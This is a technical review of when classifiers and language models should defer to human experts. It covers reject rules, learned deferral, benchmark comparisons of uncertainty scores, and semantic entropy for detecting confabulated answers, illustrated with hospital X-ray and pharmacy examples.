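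Suppose a hospital sets its threshold so that the model misreads 2% of unreviewed X-rays. The hospital then buys a new scanner, which produces a quarter of the unreviewed X-rays, and the model misreads 10% of those. The selective risk doubles to 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%. If entropy rises on the new images, the radiologist will receive more of them, which limits the number of errors that go unreviewed. If entropy doesn't rise, the number of reviews stays the same and the hospital has no sign of the problem.

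The hospital needs labeled X-rays from the new scanner, including ones the rule would accept. More held-out cases from the old scanner would only make the estimate of the old error rate more precise. Even without a shift, the guarantee is an average over patients. Selective risk can be 2% overall but 10% in a group that makes up a tenth of the patients.

### Limited reviewer time

Chow's rule does not limit how many cases the expert receives. Suppose 300 of a day's 1,000 X-rays have an error probability above 13%, but the radiologist has time for only 200. If all errors cost the same, the best policy is to review the 200 with the highest error probabilities. If the lowest of these is 20%, the effective threshold has risen from 13% to 20%. One more review would then save about 20% − 13% = 7% of the cost of an error, which the hospital can compare with the cost of hiring another radiologist.

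This policy needs all the day's scores before the first review. If X-rays arrive one at a time, the hospital has to use a threshold based on earlier scores, such as the value that 20% of last month's cases exceeded. The radiologist will then have too many cases on some days and too few on others.

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study yes-or-no decisions with a fixed budget for human review. Their scheme sets two thresholds on the probability $p$ of a positive answer. The system answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and a person reviews everything in between. If the probabilities are calibrated and the reviewer is perfect, reviewing a case prevents an error with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$. That probability is highest at $p = 0.5$, so reviewing the cases closest to 0.5, which also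 have the highest entropy, prevents the most errors for a given budget.

The best band to review changes if the goal is a high F1 score instead of accuracy. The F1 score combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives found), and it ignores correct "no" answers. The probability cutoff that maximises F1 is half the best achievable F1 score. If the best score is 0.8, the cutoff is 0.4, and reviews help most for outputs with probabilities near 0.4 instead of 0.5.

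Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases with most probabilities near 0 or 1. Reviewing 20% of them gave an F1 score of about 0.93, and further reviews added less and less. They also applied the scheme to a real system that matches database records, and calculated an F1 score above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs reviewed. But they didn't have the correct answers for those pairs and calculated the score from the system's own probabilities. The result shows what the scheme could achieve if those probabilities were right and the reviewers never made mistakes.

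Sending a case to an expert can also delay the cases that follow. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) model this queue in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, and the best rule in their model adds the expected cost of those delays to the cost of the review. If an error costs 100, a review costs 8 and the expert is always right, a case that delays no others should go to the expert when its probability of error is above 8%. If the queue is long and the case would add 12 in expected delay costs, that threshold rises to 20%.

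Saketos and colleagues' algorithm also learns the model's accuracy at each confidence level while the system is running. This is difficult because the system receives the correct answer only after an expert reviews the case. If its initial accuracy estimate for some level is too high, it accepts every case at that level and never receives the labels that would correct the estimate. The algorithm therefore uses a cautious lower estimate, which sends more cases to the expert until it has enough labels. In tests on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account was essential when the expert could not keep up, and made no difference when every review finished before the next question arrived.

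### Learning when to defer

So far we have assumed that the expert's error rate is the same for every case. In practice, a radiologist may be excellent at finding fractures but poor at finding some rare disease. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben et al., 2026) states Chow's rule for this situation: a case goes to the expert if the model's expected loss on it exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of a review.

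*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learned deferral, in which a system learns from data which cases to pass to an expert, taking into account how well the expert performs on them. The paper proves that an ordinary reject option is the special case in which the expert has the same loss on every input. Its example is a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, working with a doctor who is even worse at it.

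Suppose the model is wrong on 30% of such melanomas and the doctor on 28%. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 8, the expected cost is 36 with review and 30 without. On a second lesion, the model has a 12% chance of error and the doctor 1%, so the expected cost is 9 with review and 12 without. A rule with a fixed threshold of 13% gets both decisions wrong. It sends the melanoma to the doctor and accepts the model's answer on the second lesion, for a total expected cost of 48 instead of 39.

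Madras and colleagues tested learned deferral on criminal records and health insurance data, with a second model standing in for the human expert. In one experiment, they made this simulated expert unreliable by reversing 30% of its answers for one group. The learned rule deferred less often for that group and more often for everyone else. At every deferral rate, the combined system was more accurate than one with an ordinary reject option. The best combinations also outperformed either the model or the simulated expert alone.

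Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a simple way to train such a system. They add one output, "defer", to the classifier's $K$ possible answers. With $s$ for the softmax outputs, $y$ for the true label and $m$ for the expert's answer, the training loss is

$$-\log s_y - \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log s_{\text{defer}}.$$

The first term rewards a high output for the true label. The second rewards a high "defer" output, but only on cases that the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the outputs become proportional to the probabilities of the labels and the probability that the expert is right. If the three labels have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the expert is right with probability 0.9, dividing all four numbers by their sum gives outputs of 0.37, 0.11, 0.05 and 0.47. The "defer" output is the largest,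 so the expert gets the case. This version doesn't include a cost for expert review, although one can be added.

Another option is to train one model for the task and a second to predict whether the expert will be right, and compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag found that joint training had its largest advantage over this approach when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes, joint training reached an accuracy of 70.1%, against 62.3% for separate models. With the full training set, the average gain over a range of simulated experts was only about one percentage point. Joint training also helps when the classifier is too simple to learn the whole task, because the classifier can concentrate on cases the expert gets wrong.

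Joint training compares less favourably once the expert's time is counted. In a test based on human labels for CIFAR-10 images, it raised the system's accuracy from 95.1% with separate models to 96.3%, but it deferred 48% of the images to the expert instead of 21%. The separate models also included a model of the expert, so these experiments do not directly measure the advantage of joint training over a plain entropy threshold.

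Combining a model with a fairer expert can make the result less fair. Mozannar and Sontag studied a classifier that flagged harmless tweets as offensive more often when they were in African-American English, with a gap of 0.23 between the two rates. The gap for a simulated expert was only 0.03, but when separate confidence models decided which tweets the expert saw, the gap for the whole system rose to 0.45. A hospital should therefore measure errors for each group of patients after deferral, not just for the model and the radiologist separately.

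### Several experts

With several experts, a learned rule tends to send most cases to the most accurate one. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes this as a common problem. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) describe a radiologist who misdiagnosed a case on a day with 162 cases, when the average was 50. Overloading the most accurate expert could reduce that expert's accuracy.

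Their method sets lower and upper limits on the share of cases that each expert and the model handle. During training, it estimates which expert should handle each case, then adjusts these estimates as little as possible to satisfy the limits. They tested it on tissue images with three experts, who were 91%, 87% and 99% accurate, and a model that was 82% accurate. When the model kept about a quarter of the images, the rule without limits sent 46% of all images to the best expert and was 97.4% accurate. Dividing the work about equally lowered accuracy to 96.4%.

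On another set of images with eight experts, giving each expert an equal share of the work improved accuracy. The expert who did best on the training images did not do best on the test images, so favouring that person lowered accuracy. In the tissue test, sharing the work equally added about one error per 100 images. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious an error is, and the experiment did not measure how much an overworked expert's accuracy would fall.

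### When learned deferral is worth the data

Learned deferral can outperform an uncertainty threshold only if the expert's accuracy varies between cases and the system can predict this variation from its inputs. If a radiologist is equally reliable on every X-ray, Chow's rule with a fixed threshold is optimal. If the radiologist does better on some patients because of notes that the model doesn't receive, the system may be unable to identify those patients.

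Training requires cases with both the correct label and the expert's own answer, and standard methods need an answer from every expert on every case. Nguyen and colleagues train a model of each expert to fill in missing answers. When they removed 70% of the answers from each of two simulated experts on CIFAR-100, accuracy averaged over all coverages fell from 75% to 71%. A simpler method that left the gaps unfilled reached 68%. But filling in the answers requires a separate model for every expert, which takes a lot of computation when there are many experts. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) proposes a method that needs no expert answers on the training images.

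Good experts make few mistakes, so even a large set of their answers contains little information about where they fail. A radiologist who is wrong 5% of the time makes about 50 errors in 1,000 X-rays, and the system has to learn from those 50 which kinds of image the radiologist tends to misread. The correct labels also have to come from another source, such as a biopsy or a panel of other radiologists.

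A hospital that already uses an entropy threshold will have the radiologist's answers only for high-entropy cases. These answers do not show how the radiologist performs on low-entropy cases, including those the model gets wrong. The hospital could collect the missing answers by having the radiologist read a random sample of accepted X-rays. If the sample had independent labels, it would also show whether the selective risk had risen since the hospital set its threshold.

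## Do high-entropy predictions turn out wrong? Benchmarks of classifiers

On almost every benchmark of image classifiers, high-entropy predictions are wrong more often than low-entropy ones. Predictions with a low maximum probability are also wrong more often, and a single ordinary network provides that probability without extra computation. For choosing which cases an expert reviews, a Bayesian approximation is therefore worth its extra forward passes only if it ranks errors better than maximum probability does. Most large comparisons have found little or no advantage, but a recent study of models that answer questions about pictures reported more favourable results.

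### How much better than chance

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compares nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, including chest X-rays, retinal photographs and breast ultrasound scans. It reports AUROCs above 0.75 for finding errors on every dataset. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reports AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.96 for maximum probability on six other image datasets.

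Even with an AUROC in this range, most of the predictions sent to the expert can be right. Suppose a network reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 950 right, and a threshold flags 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. The radiologist then receives 40 wrong answers and 190 right ones. Only 17% of the flagged answers are wrong, though that is more than three times the overall rate of 5%. Of the 770 accepted answers, 10 (1.3%) are wrong.

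Real scores often catch fewer errors than this. When Bernhardt and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 20% of the correct answers, the thresholds still missed a very large share of the errors on most of their datasets.

Uncertainty scores can also be barely better than chance at detecting failures. *SpatialUQ* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.54 for Monte Carlo dropout on about 25,600 chest X-rays. However, it counted as failures the 25% of X-rays whose predicted probabilities were furthest from the labels. Those diagnoses were not necessarily wrong, so the figure is not directly comparable with the others.

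### The plain softmax score in 2022

Before 2022, researchers working on error detection, unusual inputs and Bayesian uncertainty mostly tested their methods separately, with different measures. Jaeger and colleagues compared these methods together. They trained small convolutional networks (CNNs) and a Vision Transformer, then tested them on ordinary images, corrupted images, unfamiliar variants of known classes and classes absent from training. The scores they compared included maximum probability, predictive entropy and several based on 50 dropout passes.

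The table gives some of the results as AURC multiplied by 1,000. AURC is the error rate among accepted cases, averaged over all coverages, so a value of 70 means an average error rate of 7%.

| Network and test images | Maximum probability | Entropy | Maximum probability, dropout | Entropy, dropout | Mutual information, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 77.0 | 67.0 | 72.4 | 76.9 |
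| CNN, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 289 | 308 | 269 | 273 | 282 |
| CNN, wildlife photographs | 62.3 | 62.7 | 52.6 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| CNN, tissue slides, shifted | 143 | 143 | 151 | 151 | 164 |
| Transformer, wildlife photographs | 86.1 | 85.8 | 113 | 112 | 112 |
| Transformer, tissue slides, shifted | 62.5 | 62.5 | 304 | 304 | 316 |

Entropy was about as good as maximum probability on most tests and clearly worse on CIFAR-100. It probably did worse there because, with 100 possible answers, the way probability is spread among the answers below the top one can distort entropy more. Mutual information was usually the weakest of the three dropout scores.

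Dropout generally helped the CNN, but it made the transformer much worse on some shifted data. On the shifted tissue slides, it raised the transformer's average error rate among accepted cases from 6% to 30%.

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature outperformed the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures. Their baselines included the maximum probability averaged over dropout passes, so the result is stronger evidence against elaborate scores than against averaging predictions.

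On CIFAR-100, the second network that Corbière and colleagues had trained to predict errors ranked them better than dropout did, as they had originally reported. But AURC also depends on accuracy, and training with dropout made the classifier itself more accurate. Dropout therefore had the better AURC, 67.0 against 72.7 for the second network. A hospital would have let fewer errors through with dropout, even though dropout ranked errors less well.

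Rounding can also make maximum probability look worse than it is. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a probability becomes exactly 1 once the top raw score leads the others by about 17, so all such predictions tie. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers. That difference is larger than most gains reported for new methods, so researchers who ignore rounding can easily mistake its effect for an improvement from a new method.

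Traub, Bungert and colleagues, a team that includes three of the same researchers, later showed that AURC puts too much weight on the most confident errors (*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, 2024). With 1,000 cases, an error in the model's most confident answer adds about eleven times as much to the AURC as an error in the answer ranked 500th. They proposed dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all cases, not just accepted ones, which reduces that ratio to about two. The change substantially reordered 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets. Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence that one score is better than another.

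Bernhardt and colleagues avoided some of these problems by measuring the ranking separately from accuracy. They also trained every network with dropout, including the baseline, so that a Bayesian method could not gain an advantage just from being trained with it. They compared the baseline with dropout at test time, a last-layer Laplace approximation, ensembles of three networks and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights a network reaches during training. None of these consistently outperformed the baseline. The result was the same when they repeated the tests with two other architectures, leaving out the methods that needed the most training.

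Ensembles did make the classifiers more accurate, raising accuracy from 66.3% to 68.2% on images of kidney cells and from 90.2% to 92.1% on slices of abdominal CT scans. A hospital that used an ensemble would have fewer errors to catch but would be no better at choosing which cases to review.

This seems to conflict with the CIFAR-100 tests, in which averaging five networks brought the ranking of cases closer to perfect. The measure may explain part of the conflict. Rabanser and Papernot used the gap between a classifier's accuracy and the best possible accuracy at each coverage. Averaged over all coverages, this gap is the AURC minus its ideal value. According to Traub and colleagues, that quantity still depends on overall accuracy, so some of the ensemble's apparent improvement in ranking may come from its higher accuracy.

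### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

Two years later, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) published the broadest comparison, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented 19 methods and reported ImageNet results for 18, because one had memory and stability problems at that scale. They trained each method for 50 more passes through the data, starting from the same pre-trained ResNet-50, and ran it with five random seeds. The ordinary network was 78.5% accurate.

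Most methods predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC within 0.014 of the ordinary network's. Recent methods did no better than deep ensembles or dropout. For methods that produce several predictions per image, the team tried 14 ways of reducing the predictions to one score and kept the best, which if anything favored the Bayesian methods.

Two evidential methods, which train one network to output a distribution over class probabilities in a single pass, had clearly higher AUROCs. But they were less accurate, and their advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy. A less accurate classifier may make additional mistakes that are easy to detect, which raises its AUROC without making it safer to use.

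The Laplace approximation and temperature scaling had much lower calibration errors than the ordinary network but about the same AUROC. This confirms on a large dataset that better-calibrated probabilities need not improve the choice of cases for review.

Some smaller experiments favour ensembles. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) reports tests on CIFAR-10 in which the most uncertain images were discarded first. Ranking images by disagreement within an ensemble achieved a given accuracy with fewer discards than ranking them by ordinary confidence, especially when the images were corrupted. However, the confidence scores came from a single network, so the test does not separate the benefit of the score from that of using several networks. CIFAR-10 is also a poor guide to larger problems. Mucsányi and colleagues ran 13 tasks on both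 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on nine of them the methods ranked quite differently between the two datasets.

Research on a related technique may help explain why disagreement adds so little. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) made six mild alterations to the image instead of the weights, such as a small rotation or a little noise, and scored each prediction by how consistent it stayed. On ordinary images, this score's AUROC for CNNs with frozen features was 0.057 lower than that of maximum probability, and the method needed 8 to 15 times the computation.

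They also proved that an alteration can change the network's answer only if

$$\text{lead of the top raw score} \le \sqrt{2} \times \text{size of the change in the raw scores}.$$

If the two highest raw scores are 3 and 1, the lead is 2, and the raw scores have to move a Euclidean distance of at least 1.41 before the predicted class can change. The network's normal output already contains the lead, so the alterations can add information only through how far they move the raw scores. Among images with about the same lead, that distance predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

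Abe and colleagues used ensembles to detect unfamiliar images and found that the networks disagreed mostly on images where a single network was already unsure. Networks with sampled weights may disagree in a similar way.

### Separating ambiguity from lack of knowledge

The same ImageNet benchmark tested whether mean entropy and mutual information separate ambiguity from lack of knowledge. For each of the 12 methods that produce several predictions, the two measures had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means they rank the images identically. In Jaeger and colleagues' experiments with dropout, the two measures also did not show their expected strengths under distribution shift.

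Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet's training data, so a model knows less about them. Using a different formula for the split, Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45. They also compared the methods' uncertainty with how much human annotators disagreed about each image. Almost all the methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46, so none measured ambiguity very well.

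De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that a high correlation does not prove that the measures fail. If the ambiguous images in a dataset are also the unfamiliar ones, even perfect measures of ambiguity and lack of knowledge would correlate. They instead changed one source of uncertainty at a time. Training on less data should increase only the lack of knowledge, and randomly swapping training labels should increase only the ambiguity.

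For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, mutual information passed both tests. It fell as the amount of data grew, and it hardly changed when labels were swapped (its correlation with the resulting loss of accuracy was 0.015). Mean entropy rose with label noise, as it should, but failed because it was also strongly related to the amount of training data (correlation 0.947).

The results were much worse when De Jong and colleagues built an ensemble by fine-tuning three copies of a pre-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each part of the entropy responded strongly to both changes. This may be why the ImageNet benchmark, which also used pre-trained networks, found such high correlations. The poor result is a serious limitation because developers usually adapt large models from pre-trained weights. De Jong and colleagues also measured averages over whole test sets, so even the better result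 does not show that mutual information gives the right explanation for a particular X-ray.

### A variational model that answers questions about pictures

The strongest evidence for a Bayesian method comes from a task with very low tolerance for errors. Wieczorek and colleagues fine-tuned models on VQAv2, a collection of questions about photographs, treating each question as a choice among 3,129 possible answers. They measured the share of questions a model could answer while keeping its error rate at or below a set limit. The table shows the results for BEiT-3 large, a model that processes images and text together.

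| Method | Passes per question | Accuracy (%) | Coverage at 0.5% risk (%) | Coverage at 1% risk (%) | Coverage at 5% risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 78.6 | 21.6 | 32.2 | 63.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 64 | 78.4 | 25.3 | 34.5 | 63.0 |
| Ensemble of three | 3 | 79.5 | 26.5 | 37.0 | 66.3 |
| Variational, mean weights only | 1 | 79.0 | 25.3 | 35.4 | 64.8 |
| Variational, averaged probability | 64 | 78.9 | 27.1 | 36.0 | 64.8 |
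| Variational, averaged probability minus spread | 64 | 78.9 | 28.1 | 37.1 | 64.7 |

At 1% risk, the best variational version would answer 371 of every 1,000 questions, while the ordinary model would answer 322. An expert would review 49 fewer questions, even though the two models are almost equally accurate.

About two thirds of the gain comes from variational training rather than averaging, since the mean weights alone raise coverage from 32.2% to 35.4% with a single pass. But on NLVR2, a test of reasoning about pairs of pictures, the same model's coverage at 1% risk fell from 41.1% with ordinary training to 31.1% with the mean weights, and rose to 49.2% with 64 samples.

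The last row of the table uses a selection score that Wieczorek and colleagues designed. The score is the averaged probability of the top answer minus the standard deviation of that probability across the samples. If two answers both have an averaged probability of 0.90 but standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.15, their scores are 0.88 and 0.75, so the second would go to the expert first. At low risk, this direct use of disagreement improved coverage for the variational models but gave no systematic gain with dropout. With the ordinary averaged probability as the score, the variational model falls slightly behind the ensemble, at 36.0% against 37.0%.

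The ensemble takes three times as long to train but needs only 3 passes per question instead of 64, so it may well use less compute overall for a model in heavy use. Its advantage is less clear for smaller models. With ViLT, an older and less accurate model, coverage at 1% risk was 10.6% with ordinary training, 12.3% with the ensemble and 19.7% with the variational method.

Wieczorek and colleagues also report that maximum probability consistently selected answers better than predictive entropy, so they used maximum probability, or their modified version of it, throughout. The theory behind Chow's rule predicts this result when there are thousands of possible answers.

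These gains are compatible with the tiny differences on ImageNet. AUROC weights every pair of a right and a wrong answer equally, whereas coverage at 1% risk depends almost entirely on the few errors the model is most confident about. A method can remove some of those errors and barely change the AUROC. The table fits this explanation, since the variational model's advantage over ordinary training shrinks from 6.5 percentage points at 0.5% risk to 1.5 points at 5% risk. But the tasks and models also differ, and no experiment has compared both measures on both tasks.

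Wieczorek and colleagues chose each threshold using the test questions to make the methods easy to compare, so coverage would probably be lower on new questions. Results at very low risk are also noisy, because a few confident errors can change them.

The best coverage at 1% risk is only 37%. The model is right on 79% of questions, so it could answer about 80% of them at that risk if its score ranked every right answer above every wrong one.

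Better uncertainty estimates cannot close all of that gap. Reaching the ideal would require a score that separates every right answer from every wrong one, which Rabanser and Papernot show is impossible when some cases are ambiguous. Suppose 100 X-rays each have a 50% chance of showing pneumonia, given everything visible in the image. A model will get about 50 right, and the ideal ordering would accept exactly those 50. But nothing in the images distinguishes them from the others, so even the exact posterior could not identify them. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the rest of the gap to the limits of the model, mistakes in the ranking, chance variation in finite test sets, and practical problems such as distribution shift. Coverage can therefore improve with more capable models and cleaner labels, as well as with better scores.

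### When the images change

In an early large test cited by Kalita and Singh, Ovadia and others (2019) found that uncertainty estimates get worse as data move away from the training set. Studies of this kind usually used measures such as average loss, which Jaeger and colleagues criticise for mixing calibration with ranking. For example, a model can become badly overconfident on blurred images and still be least confident about the ones it gets wrong.

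As Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted ImageNet test images more heavily, accuracy fell from 78.5% to below 25%, but the AUROC for detecting errors stayed almost constant. The same was true of nearly every method they tested. On CIFAR-10, however, the AUROC fell along with accuracy. They suggest that ImageNet's much greater variety of training images may explain the difference. If so, a hospital with a narrow set of training images should expect results closer to those on CIFAR-10.

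The share of accepted answers that are wrong can also rise while AUROC stays constant. In the earlier X-ray example, the threshold flagged 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and 1.3% of the accepted answers were wrong. If the network's accuracy fell from 95% to 25% and the threshold still flagged the same shares, 350 of every 1,000 answers would be accepted, and 150 of those (43%) would be wrong. In practice, entropy usually rises on corrupted images, so a fixed threshold would flag more of them and accept fewer wrong answers than in this calculation.

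*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, October 2026), a larger test, compared 20 scores on five ImageNet classifiers and again found maximum probability hard to beat. The 77 shifted test sets covered 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, plus one set of naturally difficult photographs and one of artistic renditions. On three of the networks, maximum probability averaged an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.85.

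Shin and Kim's own method uses information that maximum probability leaves out. In one of the networks, each image has 768 internal features just before the final layer, and many changes to these features hardly affect the maximum probability. Shin and Kim removed the main directions in which the features vary, then measured how far the remainder was from that of training images in the predicted class. Adding this distance to maximum probability almost never made the ranking worse, but it raised the average AUROC by less than 0.01 on each of the three networks. The method also cannot detect an error when the image's features look entirely typical of the wrong class. Shin and Kim did not test ensembles or other Bayesian methods, so their study shows how strong the baseline is, but not whether averaging over weights would improve on it.

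Some kinds of shift do leave room for improvement. On noisy versions of CIFAR-10 images, Kalita and Singh found that checking whether an answer stays the same under small alterations detected errors better than the gap between the two highest raw scores did. The check also separated adversarial images, which are altered to mislead the network, from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for maximum probability. A value below 0.5 means that the network was usually more confident about the attacked images than about the clean ones. But the gain on noisy images did not carry over to kinds of shift that they had not used to develop the check.

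The variational model kept its advantage on harder questions. Wieczorek and colleagues mixed VQAv2 with increasing shares of AdVQA, which has more difficult questions. Accuracy fell equally fast for all methods, but the variational model stayed better calibrated. Its coverage at 1% risk fell by about as many percentage points as the ordinary model's, so its relative advantage grew. This is a fairly mild shift, since both datasets use photographs from the same source.

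### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Many papers evaluate uncertainty estimates by how well they separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, as in the Llama 3 experiment with Samoan statements. Jaeger and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test if the purpose is to catch a classifier's errors. A network may correctly classify an X-ray from a new scanner and misclassify an ambiguous one from the old scanner. A perfect detector of unusual inputs would send the first X-ray to the radiologist and accept the error on the second.

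Suppose a network reads 1,000 X-rays, 200 of them from a new scanner. It misreads 10% of those 200 and 5% of the 800 from familiar scanners, which makes 20 errors on the new images and 40 on the familiar ones. If a radiologist reads every image from the new scanner, the hospital catches 20 of the 60 errors and misses the other 40. Reviewing 200 X-rays at random would catch 12 on average.

Experiments show the same mismatch. The Mahalanobis method scores an image by how far its internal features are from those of the training images. It was the best method in the ImageNet benchmark at recognising corrupted images, partly because Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned it on corruptions of the same strength. But it could not tell right answers from wrong ones on ordinary images. In Shin and Kim's tests, a version of it had an average AUROC for detecting errors of 0.81 on one network and 0.42, which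 is worse than chance, on another.

Detecting unusual inputs is most useful when the right answer is not among the network's options. If a patient has a disease that was not in the training data, every diagnosis the network can give is wrong, however confident the network is. In Jaeger and colleagues' comparison, methods designed for unusual inputs did best when the new images were very different from the training images, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. They lost most of that advantage when the new classes resembled the old ones.

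A hospital that expects both kinds of problem could run two checks and send an X-ray to the radiologist if either one flags it. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score and the ordinary network's uncertainty had a rank correlation of only 0.15, so the two checks would flag largely different images. The radiologist would have more X-rays to read than with one check, unless the hospital raised both thresholds, which would make each check miss more problems.

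## Entropy when the output is text

A classifier divides its probability among a fixed list of answers, so its predictive entropy is a short sum over that list. A language model that writes its answers with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce about $10^{90}$ different sequences of 20 tokens. Many of these mean the same thing, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A model can be sure of the answer and still divide its probability among many wordings. The entropy over wordings is then high, even though the model is not uncertain about anything an expert would need to check.

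### Entropy of tokens and sequences

A language model writes one token at a time. At position $t$, it gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary $V$ a probability that depends on the prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$. Token entropy is the entropy of that distribution:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)\, \log p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Averaging $H_t$ over the answer gives an uncertainty score with almost no extra computation, because the model produces these probabilities anyway.

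The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often use the length-normalised log-likelihood, which is the average log probability per token:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

An answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a total probability of 0.12, while one of 5 tokens at 0.8 each has 0.33. Length normalisation uses the average log-probability per token instead, which is −0.11 for the longer answer and −0.22 for the shorter one, so the longer answer looks more certain. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that length normalisation often works but has little theoretical justification. The average can also hide a low probability on the one token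 that matters. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the number that states a drug's dose has 0.3, the average is −0.07, so this answer looks more certain than either of the others.

Papers on training language models often report a "policy entropy". *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that the term can mean either the entropy of the distribution over whole sequences or the length-normalised average of token entropies, and that training systems usually report the average. Sequence entropy is the expected sum of the token entropies, so it can rise while the reported average falls if a model starts to write much longer answers.

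### Semantic entropy on ten answers

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and the 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues, in *Nature*, is the expanded version. The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into one group.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, $-\sum_c \hat p_c \log \hat p_c$, where $\hat p_c$ is the estimated probability of meaning $c$.

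Suppose a pharmacist's assistant program asks a model which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Six of the ten answers name KRAS G12C, which is correct, in six different wordings. Three name KRAS G12D and one names EGFR. The simplest estimate of each probability is the share of answers in the group, so the semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6 \log 0.6 + 0.3 \log 0.3 + 0.1 \log 0.1) = 0.90.$$

If all ten wordings differ, treating each one as a separate answer gives an entropy of $\log 10 = 2.30$, even if all ten name KRAS G12C. In that case, the semantic entropy is zero.

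This "discrete" version needs only the text of the answers, so it works with models whose probabilities are not public. The standard version adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to one. If the three totals are 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, the rescaled values are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and the entropy is 0.69. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

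A second language model decides whether two answers mean the same thing by checking whether each implies the other. "It targets KRAS G12C" implies "It targets a KRAS protein", but the second doesn't imply the first, so they go into separate groups. This strictness can cause false alarms. When the researchers asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the full date and others only the year, so the method separated them and flagged a correct answer.

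### The original experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models with 7 to 70 billion weights on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. Each model answered each question once at a low sampling temperature and ten times at a temperature of 1. The researchers marked the low-temperature answer right or wrong and calculated the entropy from the other ten.

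Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy over wordings averaged 0.691. Showing the model its sampled answers and asking whether the main one was true averaged 0.698. A classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal state averaged 0.687, and did worse on questions from a different source than its training questions. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, and its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

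The method is meant to detect wrong answers that change with the random seed, called confabulations. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in every sample, so the semantic entropy will be zero. The AUROC calculation included both kinds of error, so confabulations must have made up a substantial share of the mistakes. That share could be smaller in models trained differently.

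Longer texts need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person can differ in every sentence without contradicting each other. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The researchers then calculated the semantic entropy of each question's answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the questions to score the claim. This score detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. However, the method takes a lot of computation. A biography has about seven claims, so two questions per claim would require 42 extra answers.

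### Reading the entropy from one answer

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as writing one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid most of this extra computation by training a linear probe, a logistic regression on the model's internal activations. They sample ten answers to each training question, compute the semantic entropy and label it high or low, using the cutoff that best splits the scores into two compact groups. The probe then learns to predict the label from the activations for a single answer. Training it doesn't require correct answers to the questions.

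The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and questions. They worked nearly as well on the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. A hospital could therefore send some questions to a pharmacist without generating an answer.

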